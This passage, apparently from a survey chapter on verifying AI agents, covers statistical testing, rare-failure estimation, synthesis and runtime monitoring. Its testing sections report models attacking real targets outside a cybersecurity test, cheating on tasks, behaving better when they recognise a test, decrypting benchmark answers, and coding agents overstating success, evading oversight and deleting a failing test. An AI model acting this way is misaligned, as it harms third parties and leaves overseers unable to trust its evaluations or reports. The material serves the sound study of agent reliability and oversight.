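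If each execution independently fails with probability p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The payments agent makes an unapproved payment on 1 request in 1,000, so a thousand tests all pass with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 95% chance of seeing the defect at least once, the tester needs 2,995 tests, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05.

A tester normally doesn't know p and has to infer it from the test results. If all n tests pass, the tester can rule out any p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the largest remaining p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After a thousand passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This bound holds for the payments agent, but it is three times the agent's actual failure rate.

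Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty when failures do occur. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 executions. If the executions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 21% failure rate runs from about 11% to 35%. Even at a true rate of 21%, a sample of ten executions would include no such failures about one time in ten.

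*Statistical model checking* applies this kind of reasoning to rules in temporal logic. The checker generates executions at random, from a probabilistic model or from the system itself, and judges each one against the rule. The fraction that satisfy it is an estimate of the probability. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, the checker needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

executions. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445. The formula, which follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, doesn't mention the number of states. The same 18,445 executions are enough for four states or 4³⁰, so the method avoids state explosion. The price is that the answer is an estimate and might be wrong.

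Halving ε quadruples the number of executions, whereas reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it only to 26,492. An error of 0.01 is far too large for the payments agent, whose failure rate is 0.001. The formula covers the worst case, in which p could be anything, so a tester who already expects a low rate can use a formula that requires fewer executions. Even so, estimating a rate of 0.001 to within 10% of its value takes about 384,000 executions.

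Often testers only need to know whether the failure rate is acceptable. In a *sequential test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they update the evidence after each execution and stop once it is strong enough to accept or reject the agent. Suppose a company will accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 100, and tolerates a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a good agent and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a bad one. It can accept the agent after 326 passes in a row. One failure adds about 254 to the number of passes required, and the company can reject the agent if two failures occur within the first 185 executions.

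Random sampling can't replace every calculation a model checker can do. To sample from a Markov decision process, a tester first has to assign probabilities to the choices the model leaves open. The result describes the agent under those probabilities, not in the worst case.

### Very low failure rates

Some systems must be so reliable that nobody could do as much testing as these formulas require. By the rule of three, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that it has at most one such failure per billion flying hours. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

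Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but nobody can confirm that the trend continues down to such low rates without the tests that extrapolation is supposed to replace.

Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail at once only once in ten billion hours. Testing can establish each version's failure rate but not that the failures are independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program and found that different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence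 would predict.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the software changed significantly during the test, the earlier miles might no longer show how safe the cars are.

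The argument is strongest where each test has to run in real time on physical hardware. Software agents are easier to copy and speed up, so the limit for them is usually cost. If a test of an LLM agent costs ten cents, three billion tests cost $300 million.

### Searching for rare failures

The calculations above assume that the tester samples each situation as often as it occurs in use. With *importance sampling*, the tester samples dangerous situations more often. To correct for this, each failure in a situation x is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the tests.

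For the payments agent, a tester can make the approver time out in every test. The defect then appears in 1 test in 10, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes 29 tests instead of 2,995. To estimate the failure rate in normal use, the tester weights each failure by 1/100, because only 1 request in 100 normally times out. Estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 3,460 tests instead of 384,000.

The saving depends on the tester knowing which condition triggers the defect. These tests all force a timeout, so they would never reveal another defect that affected approved requests. It is safer to force a timeout in only half of the tests and weight the results by 0.02 for timeouts and 1.98 for approvals. The tester also has to know how often the approver times out in practice, since an error in that figure carries over directly to the result.

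Researchers have measured large speed-ups in testing self-driving cars. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques* (Ding Zhao and colleagues, 2017) simulated other drivers cutting in front of an automated car and reduced the driving needed by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system, including its perception, and was only 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation.

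Speed-ups of this size overcome Kalra and Paddock's objection about mileage, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. The weights are correct only if the model of traffic is correct, including its rarest events, for which there is the least data.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) tried extrapolation for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each of a limited set of queries was to produce a harmful response, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more queries. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies beyond the range Jones and colleagues could check.

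Developers can also search existing executions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records for cases where a model had reached real outside systems during a test. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which a Claude model then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because most records came from settings where such an incident was impossible or very unlikely.

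### When results do not carry over

The formulas assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 50 scenarios and repeats each one 20 times. If the correlation between repeats of a scenario is ρ, the 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5 that is about 95, and the rule of three then gives a bound of about 3% instead of 0.3%. Tests can also be dependent if the agent keeps memories from one test to the next.

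Repeated trials show how much of an agent's unreliability is random. Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced a score for this, pass^k, with *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model evidently did some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so new tasks would have been more informative than more repeats.

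In AISI's follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, the model still attacked in every sample. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A single trial would probably have suggested that the instruction solved the problem. Even with 25 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

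Test results also don't apply when the tests differ from real use. If the payments agent's approver goes on holiday and 10% of requests time out, unapproved payments become ten times as common, even though the agent hasn't changed. Similarly, Webster and colleagues' simulated flights missed the fuel defect because they never ran short of fuel.

A low failure rate may mean only that obstacles in the test prevented failures. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often they tried to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of executions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attempt an attack, their written reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, whereas that of several other models was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5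 might have attempted some attacks in an environment with fewer barriers.

Starting from real use can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each one and has a new model continue it. The conversations have to be recent. OpenAI warns that older public ones may not reveal the same failures at the same rates.

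### Agents that recognise tests

Unlike a conventional program, an LLM agent can sometimes tell that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the tests measure its failure rate in situations that look like tests. Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 tests, but it recognised 45% of them and behaved better in those than it ordinarily would. Only the other 1,650 tests are evidence of its ordinary conduct, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. If it recognised all 3,000, the tests provide no bound on its ordinary failure rate.

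It is difficult to measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 2% of executions. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The 2% figure may leave out suspicions that the model didn't write down, and the question itself may have prompted some of the answers counted in the 45%.

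Later Anthropic models attacked much less often in these scenarios, in 1% of executions or fewer, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising the test. Suspecting that a scenario is fake can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks no real people are involved may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of executions that its tool results were fabricated.

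Other evidence suggests that models are recognising tests more often. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn reported that rates rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic based this finding on the models' internal activity as well as their written reasoning. cheema objects that the company said little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

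Experiments can measure the effect of test awareness by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. peralice took a task that invited cheating and added one line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study in one environment. Hobbhahn reported a similar pattern, in which suppressing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

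Recognising a test doesn't always improve the results, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark.

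An agent that recognizes a test can also use that knowledge to pass without doing the task. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers.

Making tests indistinguishable from real use would stop models from recognizing them, but the most realistic tests can do real damage. In the incident that AISI investigated, it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. That requires simulating more of the surroundings, which gives the model more signs that it is being tested.

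*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even a measure of whether an agent recognizes tests needs data from real use to confirm that it works. Such data exist for some agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of oversight in about 2%. In one session, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work. These rates don't depend on how well a test imitates real use, but the agents were already in real use when the failures happened.

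## How synthesis builds an agent that only follows the rules

Model checking and testing can both find the payments agent's defect, but only after someone has built the agent. In synthesis, an engineer first writes the rules as a specification, and a tool then either constructs an agent that satisfies it or reports that no such agent exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed this problem for electronic circuits in 1957, and much of the research is still about hardware.

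### A game against the environment

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes synthesis as a game between an agent and its environment. The specification is an LTL formula whose propositions are divided between the two. At each step, the environment usually sets its propositions first, and then the agent sets its own. These choices produce an infinite execution, and the agent wins if the execution satisfies the formula.

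A *strategy* fixes the agent's choice after every possible history of the game. If some strategy wins whatever the environment does, the specification is realizable, and the tool returns that strategy as a finite automaton that reads the environment's choices and outputs the agent's. If no such strategy exists, the environment has a winning strategy, which the tool can return as evidence that the specification is unrealizable.

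The guarantee has to cover whatever customers and approvers do, even though they aren't usually trying to defeat a payments agent. It therefore isn't enough for some executions to satisfy the formula. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, distinguishes specifications that contradict themselves from those that require "clairvoyance". For example, many executions satisfy the rule "pay exactly when the next event will be a request", but an agent could follow it only by knowing the future.

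In the payments model, paying after a timeout is now one of the agent's possible moves rather than a defect, and the tool must determine whether the agent may use it.

### Computing the winning states

For a safety rule, the tool starts with every state in which the rule is still unbroken and removes those from which the agent can't be sure of keeping it:

1. Let W be the set of all states in which the rule is unbroken.
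2. Remove from W each environment state with at least one move that leaves W, and each agent state whose moves all leave W.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The final W is a *fixed point*, meaning another pass would not change it. The agent can stay in W forever by choosing only moves that lead to states in W. If the start state is in W, the specification is realizable.

For rule S, the tool must also track whether a request is open, so it uses the product of the payments model and the three-state automaton from model checking. Nine pairs are reachable and four of them contain Broken, so W starts with the other five.

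| Pair | Who moves | Moves that stay in W | Moves that leave W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Idle, Clear) | environment | request | none |
| (Idle, Open) | environment | request | none |
| (Waiting, Open) | environment | wait, approve, timeout | none |
| (Approved, Clear) | agent | pay | none |
| (TimedOut, Open) | agent | reject | pay |

The first pass removes nothing, so these five pairs are the winning states. The only move that leaves W is paying after a timeout. The tool deletes that move, and the result is the repaired agent. (The same list of permitted moves can also act as a filter on some other agent's choices, which researchers call a shield.)

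Losing states spread backwards if the agent has fewer options. Suppose the agent could not reject a request and had to pay after a timeout. The first pass would then remove (TimedOut, Open). The second would remove (Waiting, Open), because the approver might time out, and the third would remove (Idle, Clear), because a request leads to Waiting. (Idle, Clear) is the start state, so no agent could satisfy S. The removals also show that the environment wins by sending a request and letting it time out.

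For rule L, the tool builds up a set instead of cutting one down. It collects the states from which the agent can force an answer to the current request, starting with the Idle pairs, where no request is pending. It then adds Approved and TimedOut, because the agent can answer immediately from either. It can't add Waiting, because the environment can choose "wait" forever, so L is not realizable on its own.

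If we assume that every wait ends, Waiting joins the set too, because each move from it leads either to a state already in the set or back to Waiting, and staying there forever would break the assumption. The agent that pays after approvals and rejects after timeouts then satisfies both S and L.

### Rules that conflict only in some environments

Suppose the company also wants every request to be paid eventually, □(request → ◇pay). If every wait ends, an agent can satisfy this rule by paying after timeouts, and it can satisfy S by rejecting after timeouts. No agent can satisfy both, because the environment can let every request time out, and S then forbids every payment.

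The two rules don't contradict each other, since any execution in which the approver approves everything satisfies both. An engineer who checked only for contradictions would find nothing wrong. But a synthesis tool would report the specification as unrealizable and return the environment's strategy, which is to always time out.

The approver already times out on 1 request in 100, so the company can't safely assume that it never does. It would do better to weaken the rule to "every approved request is eventually paid", □(approve → ◇pay), which is realizable together with S and L.

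The weaker rule is worth adding in any case. S and L never require the agent to pay anybody, so if the model allowed the agent to reject approved requests, the tool could return an agent that rejects everything. A human programmer would know that a payments agent should make payments, but a synthesis tool has only the specification. An omission there can therefore do more damage than in model checking, where somebody has designed the agent with its purpose in mind.

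### What synthesis costs

*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) showed that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. In the worst case, the time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture, so no algorithm can avoid this growth for all specifications.

Pnueli attributes the two exponentials to two steps. The first translates the formula into an automaton, as in model checking. This automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning it may have to guess. For example, the automaton for the negation of L guesses which request will never get an answer. A model checker can try every guess, but an agent in a game has to move now, and the right guess may depend on what the environment does later. The second step therefore makes the automaton deterministic, which adds the second exponential.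 For a formula of length 10, the first step can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and the second about 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

The usual way out is to allow fewer kinds of rule. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, solve games whose winning condition has the form

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

Here □◇p means that p holds infinitely often. The formula requires the agent to reach each of its goals q infinitely often, provided each assumption p about the environment also holds infinitely often. This fragment of LTL is called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification can also include conditions on the initial state and safety rules for both the agent and the environment. In the payments model, L fits this fragment, with "Idle, infinitely often" as the goal and "not Waiting, infinitely often" as the assumption.

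Bloem and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of mnN² steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n the number of goals and N the number of states. Each step takes a set of states and computes all the states from which the agent can force the game into that set on the next move. With three assumptions, four goals and 1,000 states, that is at most about 12 million steps, up to a constant factor.

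The search has three nested loops. The innermost collects states in which the agent can be stuck without losing, because being stuck forever would break an assumption. This loop added Waiting to the winning states. The middle loop works backwards from a goal, one move at a time. The outermost discards states from which the agent could reach one goal but not go on to the next.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but not in the length of the specification. Thirty true-or-false propositions already give about a billion states. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the running time as singly exponential in the number of propositions. State explosion is still a problem, but the running time is no longer doubly exponential.

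How much an engineer loses by using GR(1) instead of full LTL depends on the rules. GR(1) can't express several separate conditions of the form "if p happens infinitely often, so does q". However, it covers most of the patterns that Dwyer and colleagues found in practice, according to *Spectra* (2019), a paper about a specification language for GR(1).

### How well the tools perform

Tools for full LTL do much better than the worst case suggests. The 2025 LTL track of the annual competition SYNTCOMP had 1,586 specifications and allowed an hour for each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, or 82%.

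Křetínský and colleagues then tested an improved version of their own tool, SemML, on nearly the same set with a 30-minute limit. It determined whether the specification was realizable in 1,412 cases. When it also had to produce a circuit, it solved 1,375, compared with 1,330 for Strix, the next best tool. SemML builds the automaton piece by piece and stops as soon as the part it has built is enough to determine who wins the game. A machine-learning model predicts which piece to build next, and a bad prediction slows the tool down but can't make the answer wrong.

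Averages over this set can mislead. All four tools in the comparison solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and none solved another 128. Many specifications are also the same problem in different sizes. One circuit, for example, appears in ten sizes, the largest with 27 clients.

Two studies from 2026 gave language models the same kind of problem and got very different results. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared ltlsynt with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 433 specifications known to be realizable. Ltlsynt solved 396, taking 4.6 seconds on average. GPT-5, with one attempt and a medium reasoning setting, solved 229, taking 107 seconds on average.

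In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) gave the newer GPT-5.5 the full competition set at its highest reasoning setting. It solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt. When a model checker found a mistake, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the counterexample and asked for a repair. Two rounds of repair raised the total to 1,467, or 92%. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 123.

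The guarantee comes entirely from the model checker, because the language model's design isn't correct by construction. The combination works because checking a finished design is much easier than finding one. Given enough time and memory, a conventional algorithm will either find an agent or prove that none exists, but a language model's repeated failure to find one doesn't rule one out. Schmitt and colleagues partly address this limitation by letting the language model submit a winning strategy for the environment, which the checker can also verify. Of the 1,392 specifications solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealizable.

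### Tasks that end

Many agents work on tasks that finish, and for these a tool can use LTL over finite executions, or LTLf. The agent has to end the execution at a point where the rules hold. Automata for finite executions accept or reject when the input stops, so the tool can make them deterministic by a standard construction. The goal of the game is then simply to force the automaton into an accepting state. Synthesis still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but the algorithms are easier to implement.

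A specification is often a list of rules joined by "and", so a tool can handle the rules separately and combine the results. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) introduces Cosy, a tool that does this and outperformed four leading tools on 3,380 problems. Of these, 3,200 were random formulas, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how the tools would perform on rules that people would write.

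For a payments agent that handles one request and then stops, S and "answer before stopping" are realizable under the same assumption as before. Without that assumption, the approver can still prevent the task from ending.

### Environments with known probabilities

The game treats a timeout that happens once in a hundred requests the same as one that happens every time. If the probabilities are known, a tool can instead look for a *policy* (a strategy for a Markov decision process) that satisfies a rule with at least a stated probability. The tool solves the same equations that a probabilistic model checker uses to find the highest probability. Because the agent now makes the choices, the tool keeps the action that gives the maximum in each state.

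Let x(s) be the probability, from state s, that the agent pays the current request after an approval. Then x(Approved) = 1 and x(TimedOut) = 0, so x(Waiting) = 0.99. Paying every request was unrealizable together with S, but the agent can satisfy S and pay 99% of requests.

If the agent can ask the approver once more after a timeout, the tool chooses to ask again, because that gives a 0.99 probability of an approved payment and rejecting gives 0. The overall probability of an approved payment rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so the policy would satisfy a rule that required 99.9%.

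The calculation assumes the two timeouts are independent. If the approver is on holiday, the second request will time out as well, and the true figure may be little better than 99%. A winning strategy doesn't depend on such numbers.

For other LTL rules, the tool combines the model with a deterministic automaton for the rule. It looks for groups of states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the rule with probability 1, and then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model. The problem is much harder when the agent can't observe its state exactly, such as when a robot has only a noisy estimate of its position. In that case, for infinite executions, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a given probability of satisfying the rule.

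### Planning for robots in a quarry

*Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) applies synthesis to vehicles in an autonomous quarry, dividing the problem into two layers. The upper layer plans missions by deciding which vehicle does which task and by what route, using facts known beforehand, such as fixed obstacles. The lower layer handles continuous movement and things nobody can plan for, such as pedestrians.

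For the upper layer, Gu first used the tools UPPAAL and UPPAAL TIGA, which search the possible plans exhaustively. This method is sound, meaning every plan it returns satisfies the rules, and complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists. But it can't handle large numbers of vehicles, because each added vehicle multiplies the number of combined states.

Gu's second method uses reinforcement learning, in which the tool improves a plan by trial and error in simulation. It handles more vehicles and remains sound, but it may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Completeness is probably the right property to give up, because a quarry operator loses some time if the tool finds no plan, whereas an unsound plan could cause an accident.

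### Winning by breaking the assumption

A specification usually says that the agent must follow its rules if certain assumptions about the environment hold. Logically, an agent can also satisfy this specification by making the assumptions false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players.

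The payments agent could do something similar. Suppose it has to forward each request to the approver, and the deadline starts only when it does. An agent that never forwards anything will never receive an approval or a timeout. The assumption that every wait ends is then false, so the agent satisfies "if every wait ends, every request gets an answer" without answering anyone. It also satisfies S, because it never pays.

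GR(1) tools close part of this loophole by requiring the agent to obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own, even if the agent could make some other assumption fail later. That doesn't help with a liveness rule such as L. The idle agent has not broken L at any given moment, so it can keep postponing the answer while the assumption fails.

A simple remedy is to assume only things that the agent can't prevent. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires an assumption to be realizable for the environment, whatever the agent does. "Every forwarded request ends in an approval or a timeout" passes this test, and under that assumption the agent has to forward requests to satisfy L. An engineer can check an assumption by swapping the two players and using the tool to determine whether the environment can guarantee it. But some reasonable assumptions fail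 the check because they hold only if the agent cooperates a little.

Another remedy is to change what counts as winning. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) adds a fourth nested loop to the algorithm to exclude strategies that stop the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. An extra LTL rule couldn't exclude them, because whether the agent has blocked the environment depends on what the environment could have done instead, which a single execution doesn't show.

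A related problem arises when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives the example of an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. Once too many aircraft arrive, the specification no longer requires anything, and a synthesised system might stop serving aircraft altogether. Some methods therefore require the agent to recover from up to k violations, if it has enough time between them, or to keep its own violations in proportion to the environment's. The paper finds that each method it surveys misses at least one of four goals: being correct, doing as well as possible when assumptions fail, still trying when success isn't certain, and cooperating with the environment. The loophole can be avoided in a small specification like the payments agent's, but nobody has a method that removes it in general.

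### Coarse models

Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that synthesis needs the coarsest abstraction of the four approaches. A robot moves continuously, but the game needs a finite number of states, so "turn at the junction" may be a single move. The guarantee then depends on whether the robot can carry out that move.

A game in which "turn" always succeeds can't represent a failure that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe in a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's planner could produce paths with sharp turns, its steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and its safety system braked hard when the vehicle left its path near an obstacle. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle drifted off the path and braked, which restricted its steering further. It could then get stuck in the middle of an intersection, even though each part worked as intended.

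One reply is to make the model pessimistic. If the model includes everything the physical system might do, and the environment controls the uncertain outcomes, a strategy that wins in the model also works in the system. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) suggests the same approach for neural networks that interpret camera images. The designer replaces the network with a simplified description that allows for its mistakes, then synthesises a controller that stays safe despite them.

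A pessimistic model gives the environment moves it doesn't really have. If the model allows a camera to miss any obstacle at any time, no strategy lets the car move, and the tool reports the specification as unrealizable even though a useful controller may exist. The engineer then has to add detail until a strategy appears, which makes the game larger. As long as the model includes everything the system can do, its coarseness limits what synthesis can achieve more than it weakens the guarantees. Engineers can't prove that the model does include everything the physical system can do, so they still test synthesised agents.

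### Synthesis around a language model

A synthesis tool can't produce a language model. It would need a formula for what makes an answer helpful or an invoice suspicious, and nobody can write one. The game would also be far too large to solve. A context of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible values, and each could be a separate state.

Developers train language models on examples instead, and as Fremont and colleagues point out, training doesn't make a component correct by construction. Training can still use some of the same ideas. In one experiment, a neural network that helped an aircraft taxi performed badly at certain times of day. The researchers searched for failures and used the results to design a new training set of the same size that covered those times better. Retraining removed the problem, but it didn't prove that the network would always follow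 the rule.

Current work on LLM agents therefore concentrates on the structure around the model. It mostly proposes a design and then checks it, as with the plans that He and colleagues check and the coordination protocols in TraceFix. Egolf and colleagues also tested tools that complete partly written protocols for distributed systems, a problem similar to the coordination in TraceFix. Workflow graphs like those Agentproof checks are already finite automata, so a synthesis tool could in principle generate them from rules about order.

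A controller is the simplest part to synthesise. For a payments agent built on a language model, the winning strategy for S is a small program that withholds the payment tool until an approval arrives. The same program would let a model checker prove the rule. It works as long as the language model has no other way to pay.

L is harder to guarantee, because the language model might keep looking up information and never answer the request. In the game, the language model's choices count as the environment's moves, and the engineer has to assume that it will eventually choose to pay or reject. If that assumption seems too optimistic, the engineer can let the controller itself reject the request once the language model has taken 20 steps without deciding.

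## How runtime verification judges an execution as it happens

A monitor reads the events of an execution as they happen. Like a test, it needs no model of the agent, so it can check an agent whose inner workings nobody can analyse, such as one built on a language model. But it finds the payments agent's defect only when the agent makes an unapproved payment.

### The parts of a monitoring system

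A monitor depends on *instrumentation*, the code that reports what the agent does. For the payments agent, this could be a wrapper that records every call to the payment tool, plus code that records the approver's replies. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes instrumentation for agents built with LangGraph and for two protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents. This instrumentation converts everything it records into events in a common format that includes the source, time and data.

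A mapping then translates these events into the terms of the rule. S mentions only requests, approvals and payments, while the log might contain a call to a tool named "send_money" with an account number and an amount. The mapping turns this call into "pay" and drops the rest.

Different rules may need different mappings of the same events. In one of Ferrando's examples, an agent repairs computer systems after an incident and sends out a report. One monitor checks that somebody approved the repair and that the agent recently saved a checkpoint, which requires only true-or-false propositions. Another checks the report, so it needs the recipient and the content.

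The monitor is an automaton that changes state with each event and gives a verdict. It can run alongside the agent or process a recording afterwards. Only a monitor running alongside the agent can give its verdict early enough for another component to block an action.

### Building a monitor for rule S

At any moment, a monitor has read only the beginning of an execution. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

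- **True:** every possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- **False:** no possible continuation satisfies the rule.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

They construct the monitor from the rule as follows:

1. Translate both the rule and its negation into Büchi automata, as in model checking.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton can't accept any execution.
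3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each has at most one current state after any sequence of events.
4. Feed the same events to both. If the rule's automaton has no state to move to, the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton has none, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is inconclusive.
5. Merge any states that always lead to the same verdicts.

The negation of S already has a deterministic automaton, with the states Clear, Open and Broken. The automaton for S itself has only Clear and Open, and no transition for a payment in Open. Combining the two gives a monitor with three states, which handles *request, timeout, pay* like this:

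| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Clear | inconclusive |
| request | Open | inconclusive |
| timeout | Open | inconclusive |
| pay | Broken | false |

The verdict is still inconclusive after the timeout because the agent could reject the request. It becomes false as soon as no continuation can satisfy S, but by then the agent has made the payment.

This monitor never returns "true", because the agent could always make an unapproved payment later. Other rules can be permanently satisfied. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program that must finish initialising before it starts any new threads, written ¬spawn U init. If initialisation comes first, the monitor returns "true" and can be switched off. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to return the same verdict for a rule the program can no longer break and one it hasn't broken yet.

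### Rules that a monitor cannot decide

For rule L, that every request eventually gets an answer, the verdict is inconclusive after every finite execution. No finite execution can break a liveness rule, and none can guarantee L either, because an agent that has answered a million requests might ignore the next one forever. The construction therefore produces a useless monitor, with a single state that always gives the inconclusive verdict.

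A rule is *monitorable* if every finite beginning has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. S is monitorable because a request followed immediately by a payment would always break it. L is not monitorable, and *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses almost the same rule as an example. Some unmonitorable rules can still produce a verdict at first. For example, if a rule requires *a* to hold now and *b* to hold infinitely often from the next step on, the monitor immediately returns "false" if *a* doesn't hold. If *a* does hold, it always returns "inconclusive".

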